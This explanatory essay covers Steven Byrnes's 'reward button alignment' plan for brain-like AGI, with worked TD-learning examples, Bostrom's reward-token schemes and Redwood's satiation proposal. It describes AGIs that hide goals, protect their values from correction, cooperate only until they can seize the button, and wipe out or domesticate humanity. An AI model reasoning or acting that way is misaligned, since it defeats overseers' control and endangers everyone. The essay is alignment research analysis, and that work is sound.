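# Steven Byrnes on "reward button alignment" for brain-like AGI

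## What the plan is and the kind of AI it assumes

Reward button alignment is a scheme for getting useful work out of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could invent technology, run companies and carry out long projects on its own. The programmers wire a physical button to the part of the AGI's code that registers how well things are going for it. Someone presses the button a few times, and the AGI comes to want more presses. That person can then offer to press the button if the AGI writes a working app or designs a better solar cell. The AGI works on the task because it wants the button pressed.

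Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety as a research fellow at Astera, analyzed the scheme in *Reward button alignment*, published on 22 May 2025. He compares the button to an addictive drug. A person or animal that has had a few doses wants more, and an AGI would similarly want more presses after a few. In an earlier discussion, he imagined himself as a dealer who alone can make the drug, so the AGI must do as he asks to get more. He expects the AGI to work hard for whoever controls the button without caring what happens to them, as an addict might for a dealer. He calls the scheme a terrible plan because the AGI would want to take control of the button and get rid of anyone who might switch it off, and as AGIs became more capable, one would eventually succeed.

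By "alignment", Byrnes means building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those are. In this plan, the designers intend the AGI to want a person to press a button. They could fully succeed and still have an AGI whose desires conflict with everyone's interests.

Byrnes would reject this plan, but he gives three reasons for examining it. First, people will be tempted to try it, or something close to it, whatever safety researchers think, so it is worth knowing how far it would get and what would go wrong. Second, he finds it somewhat less hopeless as one stage of a longer effort, in which developers keep an untrustworthy AGI under control while it helps them find a better method. Third, he thinks the case helps clarify unsettled arguments about AGI alignment.

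### The parts of a brain-like AGI

Byrnes's analysis assumes a particular kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI. He expects future AIs to start companies and build whole sciences from nothing, as people can, using the same algorithmic tricks as human brains. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explains that he does not mean a scan of a person's brain running on a computer, and that the AGI need not have humanlike drives. He classifies it as actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning from a numerical reward. "Model-based" means that the agent predicts the results of its plans before it acts, and the "critic" is a learned component that rates those plans. In terms of safety, he thinks its closest existing relative is MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, rather than a chatbot.

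Such an agent has a world model, which holds what it has learned about how things work. A planner, which Byrnes calls the thought generator, uses the world model to propose ideas and courses of action. The value function, or critic, estimates how good each idea is. All three learn from scratch through experience, but programmers write the reward function by hand. It outputs a number for how well things are actually going, and the value function learns to predict that number.

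Byrnes based this division on his reading of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his 2022 series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are close to random at birth. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "Steering Subsystem" whose workings the genome largely fixes. It supplies the innate drives, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good, which serve as the reward function. On this account, a squirrel and a person can have loosely similar learning algorithms but end up wanting very different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social standing.

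The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce. A reward function wired to a button would have the same limitation. It would register a signal on a wire but have no representation of a person, a promise or a finished app. Those concepts exist only in the learned part of the AGI, and the value function has to connect them with the signal.

Programmers would also be largely free to choose the AGI's drives. Byrnes thinks some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for an AGI to become intelligent. He does not think compassion and guilt are necessary, and points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well while apparently lacking some of the usual social instincts. Apart from any necessary drives, programmers can reward anything that code can detect, including a rising bank balance or a button press. If he is right about the brain,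 an AGI with a reward button and no social drives would therefore be feasible.

In *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth post of the series, Byrnes describes his account of motivation as what he currently believes and says outright that it is not a neuroscience consensus. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI either, so he deduces his predictions about the button from a design, and the main check on them is human and animal behavior.

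### How the AGI would act on a thought

Byrnes illustrates the mechanism in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the series, with an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop. The thought generator produces the idea of letting her reprogram it. That would make a cure less likely, so the idea scores badly, and the AGI drops it and tries another. The idea of tricking her into leaving the code alone scores well, so the AGI keeps it in mind, works out what should follow, and starts to act.

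The same steps apply to the button. Suppose the operator has promised to press it in return for a working app. The planner proposes "hand over the app as it is". The world model predicts that the app will crash and the operator will walk away, so the value function gives the plan a low rating and the AGI drops it. The planner then proposes "fix the crash, then show the operator", and the world model predicts that the operator will press the button. Earlier presses came just before reward, so the value function rates the predicted press highly, and some of that value passes to the plan that leads to it. The AGI settles on this plan, fills in the details and fixes the crash.

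Byrnes describes a trip to the candy store in the same way. The thought of going brings up the thought of eating candy, which has tended to come just before reward, so the trip seems like a good idea. This doesn't require calculating a total of future rewards. This is also why the AGI could take on a job it has never done, because it only needs to see that the job leads to something it already wants.

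The plan's obvious weakness is that the AGI could also get the button pressed by taking it from the operator. If the AGI predicts that this would work, and its value function has learned to assign value to presses regardless of who makes them, it can rate taking the button as highly as honest work, or higher.

### Wanting the press and wanting reward

Here, the AGI "wants" something if its value function gives high ratings to plans that lead to it. Under Byrnes's plan, it wants an event in the world, which is a person pressing a button. Readers of the post tended to take this to mean that the AGI wants reward itself, and Byrnes corrected them in the comments. Eating triggers reward in the brain, but a hungry person wants to eat and is thinking about lunch. Wireheading means going after the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the mechanism that produces it. Byrnes argued that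 wanting the button pressed is no more wireheading than wanting food is. He wondered whether his choice of name had caused the confusion, and whether "big red button" would have been better.

A few weeks earlier, in the comments under *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes wrote that an agent that can see the button will probably want it pressed, and will seize it if it can. The agent wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even though that would produce the same reward.

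One commenter asked whether the agent would still ignore the wire if it already knew that buttons are often connected to wires. The commenter suspected that a slightly smarter agent would pursue the reward itself rather than the button press. Byrnes replied that he had been assuming an agent that understands how the button works, keeps a drawer of similar buttons and wires them up for its own projects. He added that he considers himself reasonably smart and still doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs.

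The commenter was not persuaded, and attributed people's reluctance to take such drugs to evolution instead of learning within a lifetime. The commenter argued that a very dim agent would be happy watching videos of the button being pressed, a brighter one would insist on the real button, and a slightly brighter one still would start to realize that a wire runs from the button to its own reward circuit. The commenter thought this too delicate a balance to rely on. The drug example does show that someone can understand a source of reward without wanting it, but the protection is limited, because Byrnes accepts that an agent that shorted the wire even once would want to do it again. He said that the AGI would probably not also want reward as such, given the constraints he was assuming, but that he could not rule it out, so operators would have to guard the wire as well as the button.

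### Where the idea came from

Byrnes raises and rejects the button idea in *The technical alignment problem*, first published in March 2022, while discussing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to go wrong once someone optimizes for it. Programmers might like an AGI that does what they mean, but they have to express that wish in code. One suggestion is for a person to press a "Reward" button whenever the AGI does what they mean. Byrnes objects that the programmers could end up with an AGI that tortures people unless they press the button. In the January 2026 revision of the post, he refers readers here to the 2025 analysis.

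The fuller version grew out of an argument in April 2025. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, had predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that powerful AIs would learn mostly from their own experience. They also suggested steering such AIs with a reward that combines measurements, such as heart rate or exam results, according to what the user asks for and how satisfied the user is. Byrnes agreed with the prediction but thought the steering method would produce an AI that cooperates only while doing so benefits the AI.

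A commenter suggested that companies might be unable to build very capable AI until they stopped agents from exploiting flaws in their reward, for example by writing papers that look good but don't hold up, or code that passes its tests but doesn't run properly. The commenter added that the solution might also help with safety. Byrnes offered the button as a counterexample. If a person presses it only when they are sure they won't regret it, the reward tracks what the person wants, and the AI has no metric to exploit until it can grab the button. The commenter objected that keeping people in the loop would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that earns a billion dollars by carrying out a project entirely alone, with a person pressing the button once at the end.

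Byrnes first relied on the reward button to argue that a company could profit from an AI that would turn against it if given the chance, and that commercial pressure would not force anyone to solve alignment first. This may be why so much of the later post argues that the plan can work in the short run.

### Whether the analysis covers language models

Byrnes does not think his account of brain-like AGI carries over directly to large language models, which make up most AI in use today. He restated his reasons on 24 July 2026 in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it by people, and then to copy chosen examples, both of which are forms of imitation. Afterwards they use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes accepts that this last stage matters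 a great deal in practice, but credits imitation with far more of what the models can do.

Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence. Reinforcement learning conveys very little information for the computing power it uses. He estimates that if it took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. The reasoning that models write out before answering is still mostly legible, whereas heavy optimization for reward alone should have pushed it toward gibberish. In some experiments, models without the final stage of training could solve the same problems as models with it, given up to about a thousand attempts. Byrnes warns that those experiments are old by the field's standards and used open models instead of the best ones.

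He also gives a calculation with made-up numbers, in which a model with random weights has one chance in 10^100 of completing some task, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation contributes log₂(10^97), or about 322 bits, and reinforcement learning contributes log₂(900), or about 10. Byrnes points out that those 10 bits turn a model that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds.

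If he is right about this, the comparison with a drug fits language models poorly. A brain-like AGI would do a task because its plan ends in a button press, whereas he thinks a language model mostly does what a person would have written in similar circumstances, and reward adjusts habits it already has. He also doubts that the simpler reinforcement learning methods, which don't plan with a world model, produce the explicit sense of doing one thing for the sake of another that the bargain relies on. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some support with a different argument, that the usual setup for this training in language models is so simplified that it doesn't quite need reinforcement learning.

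Commenters on the July post raised serious objections. One argued that counting information misses the point, because the goals and reasoning ability that matter for safety may take very little information to store, while trivia such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for takes some too. Byrnes said he basically agreed with the larger picture, and added that imitation also shapes goals. Another asked why companies would spend 20% or more of their compute on reinforcement learning if it contributed so little. Byrnes then changed a heading about its contribution to capabilities to refer only to information content. The revised claim is easier to defend but less useful for predicting how a model will behave. There is also contrary experimental evidence. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning let models solve problems that the original models never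 solved in any number of attempts. Byrnes is open to the result but thinks they haven't proved it.

In an early 2026 interview, Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, challenged Byrnes on a different point. Coding agents had improved so much, and stayed so obliging, that Shapira suspected language models might come to do everything the human brain can do, without a new paradigm. Byrnes admitted that he would have underestimated the agents' progress if forced to guess beforehand, but he still expected the models to struggle with problems far from anything in their training data.

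That expectation is harder to hold now. By late 2026, language-model agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In July, Byrnes had said that experts could quickly absorb the earlier mathematical results using concepts they already had, so the models were not building up a new body of ideas as the program AlphaZero did for Go. His claim about imitation could still be right, because success at a task doesn't show which stage of training produced it. But his further claim, that language models will never be able to make some kinds of discovery, looks considerably weaker.

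Byrnes's position allows that the button analysis could become relevant to language models. He thinks these models get much of their decency from human text, and that further reinforcement learning dilutes it. He already sees in them the kind of ruthless goal-seeking he associates with reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* he allowed that his rule of thumb about imitation might stop holding if developers scaled up reinforcement learning enough. He said people should then worry more about scheming, in which models act cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control.

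## How the AGI is made to want the button pressed

An AGI has no reason to care about a button that nobody has pressed yet, even one connected to its reward function. Its value function first has to learn to rate presses highly. Byrnes expects this to happen if the developers take some care, and *Reward button alignment* gives five conditions they should meet, described below in roughly the order a developer would deal with them.

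### Preparing the AGI

The AGI should understand the world fairly well before the first button press. Byrnes suggests that it learn in a sandbox, a closed training environment, from material such as YouTube videos. He holds that an agent can only want things it has a concept of. Someone might enjoy an unfamiliar pattern when they come across it, but they could not have planned to bring it about. If the presses began too early, the AGI would have no concept of a person pressing a button, and it might come to value a patch of red on a screen instead.

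The developers then have to deal with anything else the reward function rewards. Suppose a curiosity drive gives a reward of 12 for learning something new, and a press gives only 10. The AGI might then read about beetles when it should be writing the app. Byrnes would keep rival rewards well below the button's, or turn them off and reset the value function to zero so that old preferences don't persist. He says this wouldn't necessarily ruin the AGI's abilities. The reset would leave the world model intact, and an AGI that wants presses still has a reason to learn whatever a job requires. But a value function can also hold useful judgment about which lines of thought are worth pursuing, and the AGI might have to relearn some of that.

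Next, someone has to press the button a few times, because an AGI that had only heard about the button would understand it but be indifferent to it. Byrnes compares this to cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows from reading that it would give him intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. People become addicted to cocaine by using it, and he expects the AGI's value function to depend on direct experience in the same way.

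The AGI also has to see each press, perhaps through a video feed. Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, credit assignment favors whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. He gives the example of being punched in the back while walking down the street thinking about last night's television. His brain has to turn its attention to the punch before it assigns blame, or the show would start to remind him of back pain. Similarly, an AGI that couldn't see the button would assign the credit to whatever it happened to be doing. With the video feed, it sees a press just before every reward.

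Finally, the operator needs a record of keeping promises. An AGI can want button presses very much and still not work for them if it has learned that the operator tends to find excuses not to press the button.

### What a press does to the value function

Byrnes describes the learning process in words. After the AGI carries out a plan, its value function changes to match the reward function better, through temporal-difference learning. The textbook form of the rule is:

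V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

V(now) is the value function's rating of the present situation, V(next) is its rating of the next one, and r is the reward received in between. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the rating, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of what comes later. The term in brackets is the error in the old rating. The rating rises if things turn out better than the value function predicted and falls if they turn out worse.

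Suppose, for illustration, that a press brings a reward of 10, that nothing else of value comes after it, and that α is 0.5. The sight of a press starts with a rating of 0. Each press closes half of the remaining gap between the rating and 10, so the first raises the rating to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, the second to 7.5 and the third to 8.75.

Some of this value also passes to whatever comes before the press. Suppose γ is 1 and the operator always walks across the room to reach the button, and the walk itself brings no reward. The first time, the press still has a rating of 0, so the walk's rating stays at 0. The second time, the press has a rating of 5, so the walk's rating rises to 2.5.

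| Presses so far | Rating of the operator walking over | Rating of the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |

The rule can also correct a mistake. Suppose the AGI sees another red button and initially rates a press of it at 6. If someone presses it and no reward arrives, the rating falls to 6 + 0.5 × (0 − 6) = 3. A second press without reward lowers it to 1.5.

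This example has a separate entry for each scene, but a brain-like AGI's value function would generalize from one scene to another, which is how an untested button could start at 6. Byrnes thinks this generalization is the part that is hard to predict.

### Why a few presses might be enough

Reinforcement learning is notorious for needing repetition. AlphaZero needed its reward function to trigger millions of times before it played Go very well. Byrnes doesn't think this limitation applies to reinforcement learning in general. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, he can skillfully get back to it, including booking a table and working out which bus to take while the road is under construction. People also reached the moon without millions of attempts, because they expected status, job security and so on if they got there, and worked out how to do it.

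AlphaZero had to learn from its wins and losses both which positions were good and how to reach them. Someone who enjoys a meal at a new restaurant already knows how to book a table and catch the bus, and only has to learn that this restaurant is worth another visit. Similarly, an AGI with a good world model could already work out how to get the button pressed, and would only have to learn to want it pressed.

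One commenter thought this was at odds with how animal training works. Byrnes replied that if dogs understood English, he could offer one a treat for walking on its hind legs and it would try. An operator could tell the AGI what to do, but trainers can't explain to a dog what they want, so they have to use shaping, in which they reward a series of small steps toward the behavior.

These examples are good evidence that the AGI wouldn't have to practice each job for reward, but weaker evidence about how quickly the desire itself would form, which depends on the learning rate. If α were 0.01 instead of 0.5, three presses would raise the rating only to about 0.3, and it would take 207 to reach 8.75. Drugs and memorable meals suggest that human brains can make large updates from single experiences, but whether an AGI's value function would do the same depends on its design. The learning rate matters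 little here, though, because a company hoping to earn a billion dollars from the AGI could easily press a button 207 times.

### Why Byrnes calls it "easy mode"

Inner alignment, in Byrnes's usage, means getting the value function to match the reward function. He thinks this is hard in general but calls the reward button case "easy mode", for two reasons. The first is that a button press is a conspicuous event that reliably comes just before the reward, so credit assignment can easily connect the two. That would be much harder with the things people might want a superintelligence to care about. His examples include a desire to be helpful and a desire for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer), neither of which corresponds to a single visible event.

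His other reason is the assumption that security is good enough to leave the AGI no workable way of getting presses except by doing what the operator asks. That assumption rules out cases in which an agent learns or invents something new and changes its strategy as a result. So his optimism applies only to an AGI that developers can still contain, and he says that aligning more powerful ones is the problem that matters.

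### Whether the desire would form and last

A commenter on *Reward button alignment* used Byrnes's drug comparison to argue against him. Addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug, and a smart AGI might likewise see its desire for the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it.

Byrnes answered that addicts want to quit because they have many other innate drives, all competing with the drug. His plan switches those drives off first. He compared the result to clinical depression, in which music, popularity and curiosity all lose their appeal. If the button still felt good to someone in that state, nothing would compete with it. This answers the objection, but it takes the plan further from the evidence for it, because human addicts keep their other drives and so can't show how a mind with only one would behave. The answer also depends on the developers switching off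 all the other drives. If they left some curiosity in place because the AGI needed it, the conflict could return in a milder form.

Another commenter said the addiction would be worse in an AI than in a human. Human addicts tend to lose mental ability as the addiction progresses, which limits the harm they can do, but an AI that learns from reward could become more capable as it collects more.

The first commenter also doubted that the AGI would come to want this particular button. Like addicts who look for a better drug, it might seek the mental state that a press produces, an extreme version of that state that no press could cause, or a world that somehow resembles the ideas it had around the time of the presses. Byrnes thought the commenter was imagining an AI that stops learning after release, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning. If it wanted other red buttons pressed, it would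 try them, find the results disappointing and lose interest, like the AGI whose rating fell from 6 to 1.5. He didn't think this would take many repetitions.

That reply works for mistakes the AGI can easily test. Byrnes says it may fail if the AGI does something irreversible, such as rewriting its own code, before finding out that the result is unsatisfying. It may also fail if the AGI deliberately avoids some experience, as people avoid addictive drugs, and so never learns what it is like. A goal that takes decades to achieve would pose a similar problem, because the disappointment would come too late. Disappointment also wouldn't discourage the AGI from pursuing a substitute that does bring reward. Byrnes agrees that the AGI might build a second button and connect it to its own reward channel, and he relies on cybersecurity to prevent that.

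The wire behind the button is another substitute of this kind. The commenter who asked Byrnes about the wire also brought up videos of the button being pressed, and Byrnes again answered by appealing to continued learning. He imagined a woman who has always liked jazz but is now depressed. She puts on a record, doesn't enjoy it, turns it off and probably won't bother next time. An agent that watched a video and got no reward would lose interest in much the same way.

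Byrnes needs a different answer for the wire, since shorting it would produce the reward. He argues that the AGI would decide whether to break into the wall using its current value function, which no experience of a short circuit has yet changed. That value function rates the pressing of the connected button as the best thing in the world. Breaking the setup would put an end to those presses and also make the AGI stop caring about them.

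Credit assignment gives Byrnes's view some further support. He thinks the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit, because once the value function predicts the reward, little error remains for it to learn from. In the example, the error falls from 10 to 1.25 after three presses. But the AGI may be thinking about its reward circuit during the first press, when the error is largest, and some credit could go to that thought.

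### Values picked up along the way

Simon Skade, who writes about AI alignment, raised what may be the hardest of these objections. Skade asked whether the value function would depend only on how many presses a plan is expected to bring, or would also come to assign value to things that usually lead to presses. These could include the operator walking toward the button or, more generally, gaining relevant knowledge. Skade calls such values "shards" and wondered whether an AGI that reflected on its own motives would keep some of them alongside the desire for presses.

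The table shows how this could start. After three presses, the operator's walk has a rating of 5, although it has never brought any reward by itself. If the operator later walked over several times without pressing the button, the rating would fall, and the AGI would normally lose its attachment to the walk. But knowledge and resources are useful for nearly every job, so the AGI might never have the experience that would correct its attachment to them.

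Skade also described a more worrying case, in which an AGI that had come to value something else might notice that the rewards could change its values. To protect those values, it could work faithfully for presses until it could destroy the setup. Skade asked whether the value function would recognize that this plan was bad for presses. Even so, Skade thought reward button alignment was probably a relatively feasible problem for brain-like AGI.

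Byrnes replied to a separate remark of Skade's about the risk of astronomical suffering, but did not answer these questions in the thread. He did tell another commenter that AGIs of this kind will almost definitely have a model of their own values, and will prefer to keep those values stable even when changing them would bring more reward. He needs something like this to explain why the AGI leaves the wire alone. However, the same preference could lead the AGI to protect a stray value from the disappointments that are supposed to correct it. The outcome probably depends on whether the AGI learns a clear preference for presses before it becomes good at protecting its values, and Byrnes gives no argument that it would.

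### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

A well-known argument by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), seems to rule the plan out. Turner argued that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, and that these are usually about something other than reward. He thought many people had confused this effect with what the agent wants when they assumed that a sufficiently smart agent trained on reward would end up pursuing reward itself.

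Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. The robot is attending to the trash when the button is pressed, so the presses strengthen its habits of noticing trash and putting it away. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would want to, since this would only make it more inclined to press buttons in future. It has never received a reward for thinking about the button. If it cares about tidying up, it can also foresee that it would stop tidying if it became a button-presser, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

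A commenter asked how Byrnes's post fitted with Turner's argument, and Byrnes replied that both were correct. Turner denies that an AGI will inevitably come to want the button pressed, while Byrnes claims only that developers who want this outcome can produce it by following his instructions.

In both setups, credit for the reward goes to whatever the agent has in mind when it arrives. Turner's robot is looking at trash at that moment and comes to want tidiness, while Byrnes's AGI is watching someone press a button and comes to want presses. Turner agrees in the essay that an AI that happened to hit its reward button early in training would become more likely to hit it again. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee this effect, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib, but Byrnes's plan in effect deliberately disregards that advice.

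Turner's argument also gives a reason for the reset. An AGI that already cared about mathematics, and understood that the button presses would change what it cared about, might look away from the video feed. With its value function reset to zero, it would have no earlier goal to protect.

Byrnes attributed part of his difference with Turner to the algorithms each had in mind. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free" methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without using a model of the world to plan. Byrnes doubts that these simpler methods could support the bargain of work for button presses. When he goes upstairs for a sweater, he doesn't enjoy the climb and knows he is making it only to get the sweater. An AGI would have to see its work the same way, as something it does only to get the button pressed.

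Turner's essay assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. Turner gave up this part of the reasoning in a 2025 note, because a language model has read about reward, and so already has thoughts about it, before reinforcement learning begins. Byrnes's AGI would be in a similar position after its time in the sandbox, which makes it somewhat more likely to want reward as well as button presses.

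Others reject Turner's conclusion more broadly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, recounts an argument by the pseudonymous writer gwern that a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. In the discussion, one participant thought this was clearly true of smart agents that plan with a world model and choose whatever they estimate will bring the most future reward. Byrnes's AGI is supposed to choose by how good an idea seems now instead. If he is wrong, the AGI would treat the press as only a means to reward. It would still work for the operator as long as a press was the only way to get reward, but it would have a strong reason to go for the wire.

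## Paying for work and guarding the button

Once the AGI wants presses, the operator can offer them in return for work. In Byrnes's main example in *Reward button alignment*, the operator gives the AGI a bank account with $100,000 in it and promises to press the button if the operator can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The operator will press it a year after the withdrawal, and will use that year to look for lawbreaking and other "funny business". The operator alone decides what counts as funny business, so the AGI should ask beforehand if it is unsure.

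The operator only has to read a bank balance and hire competent lawyers and accountants, without needing to understand how the AGI made the money. The year's wait gives the police or the public time to report any harm that the accountants missed. Byrnes compares the operator to an umbrella owner, who can tell whether the umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

One commenter thought this contradicted Byrnes's case against Silver and Sutton. He had challenged readers to write down any reward function meant to support human well-being, and promised to explain how an AI could exploit it. The commenter thought the billion-dollar offer had just as many loopholes. Byrnes replied that he could see the money in his account and would have the waiting period to investigate. A fixed formula rewards any trick its author failed to foresee, but an operator who discovers the trick within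 the year can refuse to press the button. Byrnes makes this claim only for work whose results people can judge, and he thinks they can't judge alignment research that way.

The example assumes that the AGI believes the promise and cares only about presses. It also assumes that the AGI can't manipulate or threaten the operator, take the button, or run copies of itself beyond the operator's reach. Byrnes admits that this is rather implausible for an AGI that can make a billion dollars alone. He suggests that the operator might have taken strong precautions, or might ask for something easier, such as a successful app. The easier job makes the example more believable but weakens his larger claim that the plan could automate the economy and earn trillions of dollars before it fails. If AGIs learn to run companies and to get around their operators at about the same time, the profitable period could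 be short.

### Why profits would give no warning

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes how programmers currently deal with agents that pursue the wrong goal. They train the agent and watch it. If it misbehaves, they turn it off, change the reward function or training environment, and try again. For example, one agent in a boat-racing game collected points by going in circles while on fire, and programmers could respond by rewarding it for passing markers along the course.

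This works until an agent can plan around it. A person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch from home. Similarly, if an AGI expects its programmers to turn it off once they learn what it wants, it has a reason to hide its goals. Byrnes therefore expects profits and impressive demonstrations to keep growing until AGIs reach a certain level of capability, at which point they would fairly suddenly become a threat to humanity's existence.

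An AGI could deliver the billion dollars whether it would never take the button or would take it at the first opportunity. The money is good evidence of skill but weak evidence of what the AGI would do if it could get presses without working. Byrnes doesn't expect commercial pressure to expose the difference either. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that companies know how to train away obvious dishonesty, such as the lying seen in OpenAI's o3 model, but can make plenty of money from a scheming AGI until it turns on them.

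Byrnes compares this to slavery, which was profitable for owners even though the people they enslaved might revolt. The comparison also suggests there could be some warning, because owners saw escapes and failed revolts. An AGI that overestimated its chances might give itself away the same way. For the change to come as suddenly as Byrnes expects, the AGI would have to judge its opportunities well, or the company would have to treat early attempts as faults to fix, and carry on.

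The commenter who raised the loopholes said it would be a very hopeful sign if a highly capable AGI went a year without seizing the button when it could have. Byrnes agreed. But in his example, the AGI can't seize the button, so a year without incident would mainly show that the security had worked.

### Bostrom's buttons and tokens

Byrnes turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for ways to delay a seizure of the button. Bostrom divides methods of controlling an AI into limits on what it can do and choices about what it wants. A summary on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists incentives among the limits, along with methods such as confining the AI. The schemes that interest Byrnes combine incentives with a choice of what the AI wants.

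In the first, designers give the AI the final goal that a red button in a bunker should never be pressed. The button could be made of Play-Doh and connected to nothing, because the AI's goal concerns the press itself, not its effects. The AI only has to believe that the button is more likely to stay unpressed if the AI serves its operators than if it rebels. It doesn't need to be able to find out whether anyone has pressed the button.

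In the second scheme, the operators reward the AI with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret numbers that the designers generate before they build the AI. The AI values receiving these tokens as an end in itself. It can't produce them by tampering with its own reward, because it doesn't know the numbers. The operators hand them out at a steady rate and can quickly destroy the rest if the AI tries to seize them.

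An AI that valued every token equally might still gamble. Suppose it expected 1,000 tokens from cooperating and had a 2% chance of seizing 100,000. The gamble would be worth 2,000 tokens on average, so the AI would take it. Bostrom avoids this by making each token worth much less than the one before. The first gives the AI 99% of its maximum possible utility, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. After two tokens it has 99.99% of the maximum, so seizing 100,000 would add almost nothing.

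Bostrom then supposes that rebelling always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating reduces the risk to below 1%. If losing one token also ends the supply, and the maximum utility is 1, an AI that cooperates has at least a 99% chance of a token worth 0.99, so its expected utility is at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. An AI that rebels has at most a 98% chance of avoiding the loss. Even if it then gets every token, its expected utility is at most 0.98, so it should cooperate. The same comparison holds after each payment, with the utilities at stake a hundred times smaller each time. Cooperation would no longer be guaranteed to be the better choice if the AI could lose one token and still collect the next, because it would then lose very little utility if a rebellion failed.

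The guaranteed margin is only 0.0001, and Bostrom warns that the AI may not trust its operators. They could change their minds, demand more, fail to notice that the AI has done its part, or become unable to deliver the reward. If such problems raise the risk of no reward to 3% and the risk from rebelling is still 2%, cooperation is worth at most 0.97. Rebellion is worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the AI should rebel.

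Byrnes's billion-dollar offer would do poorly by this standard. The year's wait gives the operator more time to die or have second thoughts, and sole discretion over "funny business" gives them an easy excuse not to press the button. These terms protect the operator, but they also give the AGI reason to doubt that it will get its press. The offer also conflicts with Bostrom's steep discounting, which is meant to stop the AI from making long-term plans to get more tokens. Turning $100,000 into $1 billion takes long-term planning, and an AGI too impatient for a takeover might be too impatient to build a company. The operator could reward smaller steps along the way, but would then have to judge whether each step was useful, which takes more skill than checking a bank balance.

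Byrnes thinks Bostrom's discussion is dated, mainly because it assumes that designers can simply give an AI a final goal or a utility function. A brain-like AGI would have to learn what to want. A Play-Doh button would never affect its reward, so its value function would not learn to rate the button as good or bad. Developers would also have trouble installing Bostrom's 99% schedule, because they could choose the reward for each token but not exactly how the value function would rate a large hoard of them.

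Byrnes thinks the basic idea of tokens can be kept, presumably with a reward function that checks each token's secret number and gives reward if it is valid. The AGI would then learn to want tokens much as it would have learned to want button presses. He also thinks most of Bostrom's warnings still hold, and he considers tokens only marginally better than a button on a wall, even if several people have to agree before releasing one. He doesn't explain why in detail, but one likely reason is that secret numbers prevent forgery while people still decide when to release tokens, and an AGI that could deceive or coerce one person might manage it with several. Byrnes has also suggested keeping the tokens in a guarded underground bunker with no network connection, which he thinks would only postpone the catastrophe and let people make more money in the meantime.

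Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a more recent scheme with similar arithmetic. Developers would give an AI nearly everything it wants that costs them little, unless they caught it undermining their control. They would set the payment so that the AI valued it as much as a 99% chance of getting the cheap outcome it most wanted. If all its unintended wants were cheap to satisfy, the AI would try to take over only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would pay. That threshold is about 96% if the AI is 97% confident of payment, and about 50% if it is 50% confident.

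The proposal comes with a warning that it won't work indefinitely, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity could be nearly certain of success. It also depends on the AI's wants taking few resources to satisfy. Byrnes's developers would at least know what their AGI wanted, because they had installed the desire themselves. But if it cared about button presses in the distant future, no one today could guarantee them. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested making the AI care only about reward within its current task, which could reduce the risk of a seizure. Like Bostrom's discounting, this would probably make the AI less useful for long projects.

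### Why the AGI would take control

The AGI could turn against the operator without any change in what it wants. While security is good, it expects an attempt to seize the button to fail, so it keeps working. If it later becomes more capable or finds a weakness in the security, the same desire for button presses gives it a reason to seize the button, because it could then get presses without doing the work, waiting a year or risking the operator's refusal.

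Even if the AGI controlled the button, people could still destroy it or cut the wire, so Byrnes thinks the AGI would probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity if it could. He is much less sure what else it would do. It might force people to press the button over and over, or drug or brainwash them into wanting to. It might be content with a robot pressing the button, or build more buttons and connect them all to itself. He also imagines it "domesticating" humans into a similar-looking species of enthusiastic button pressers.

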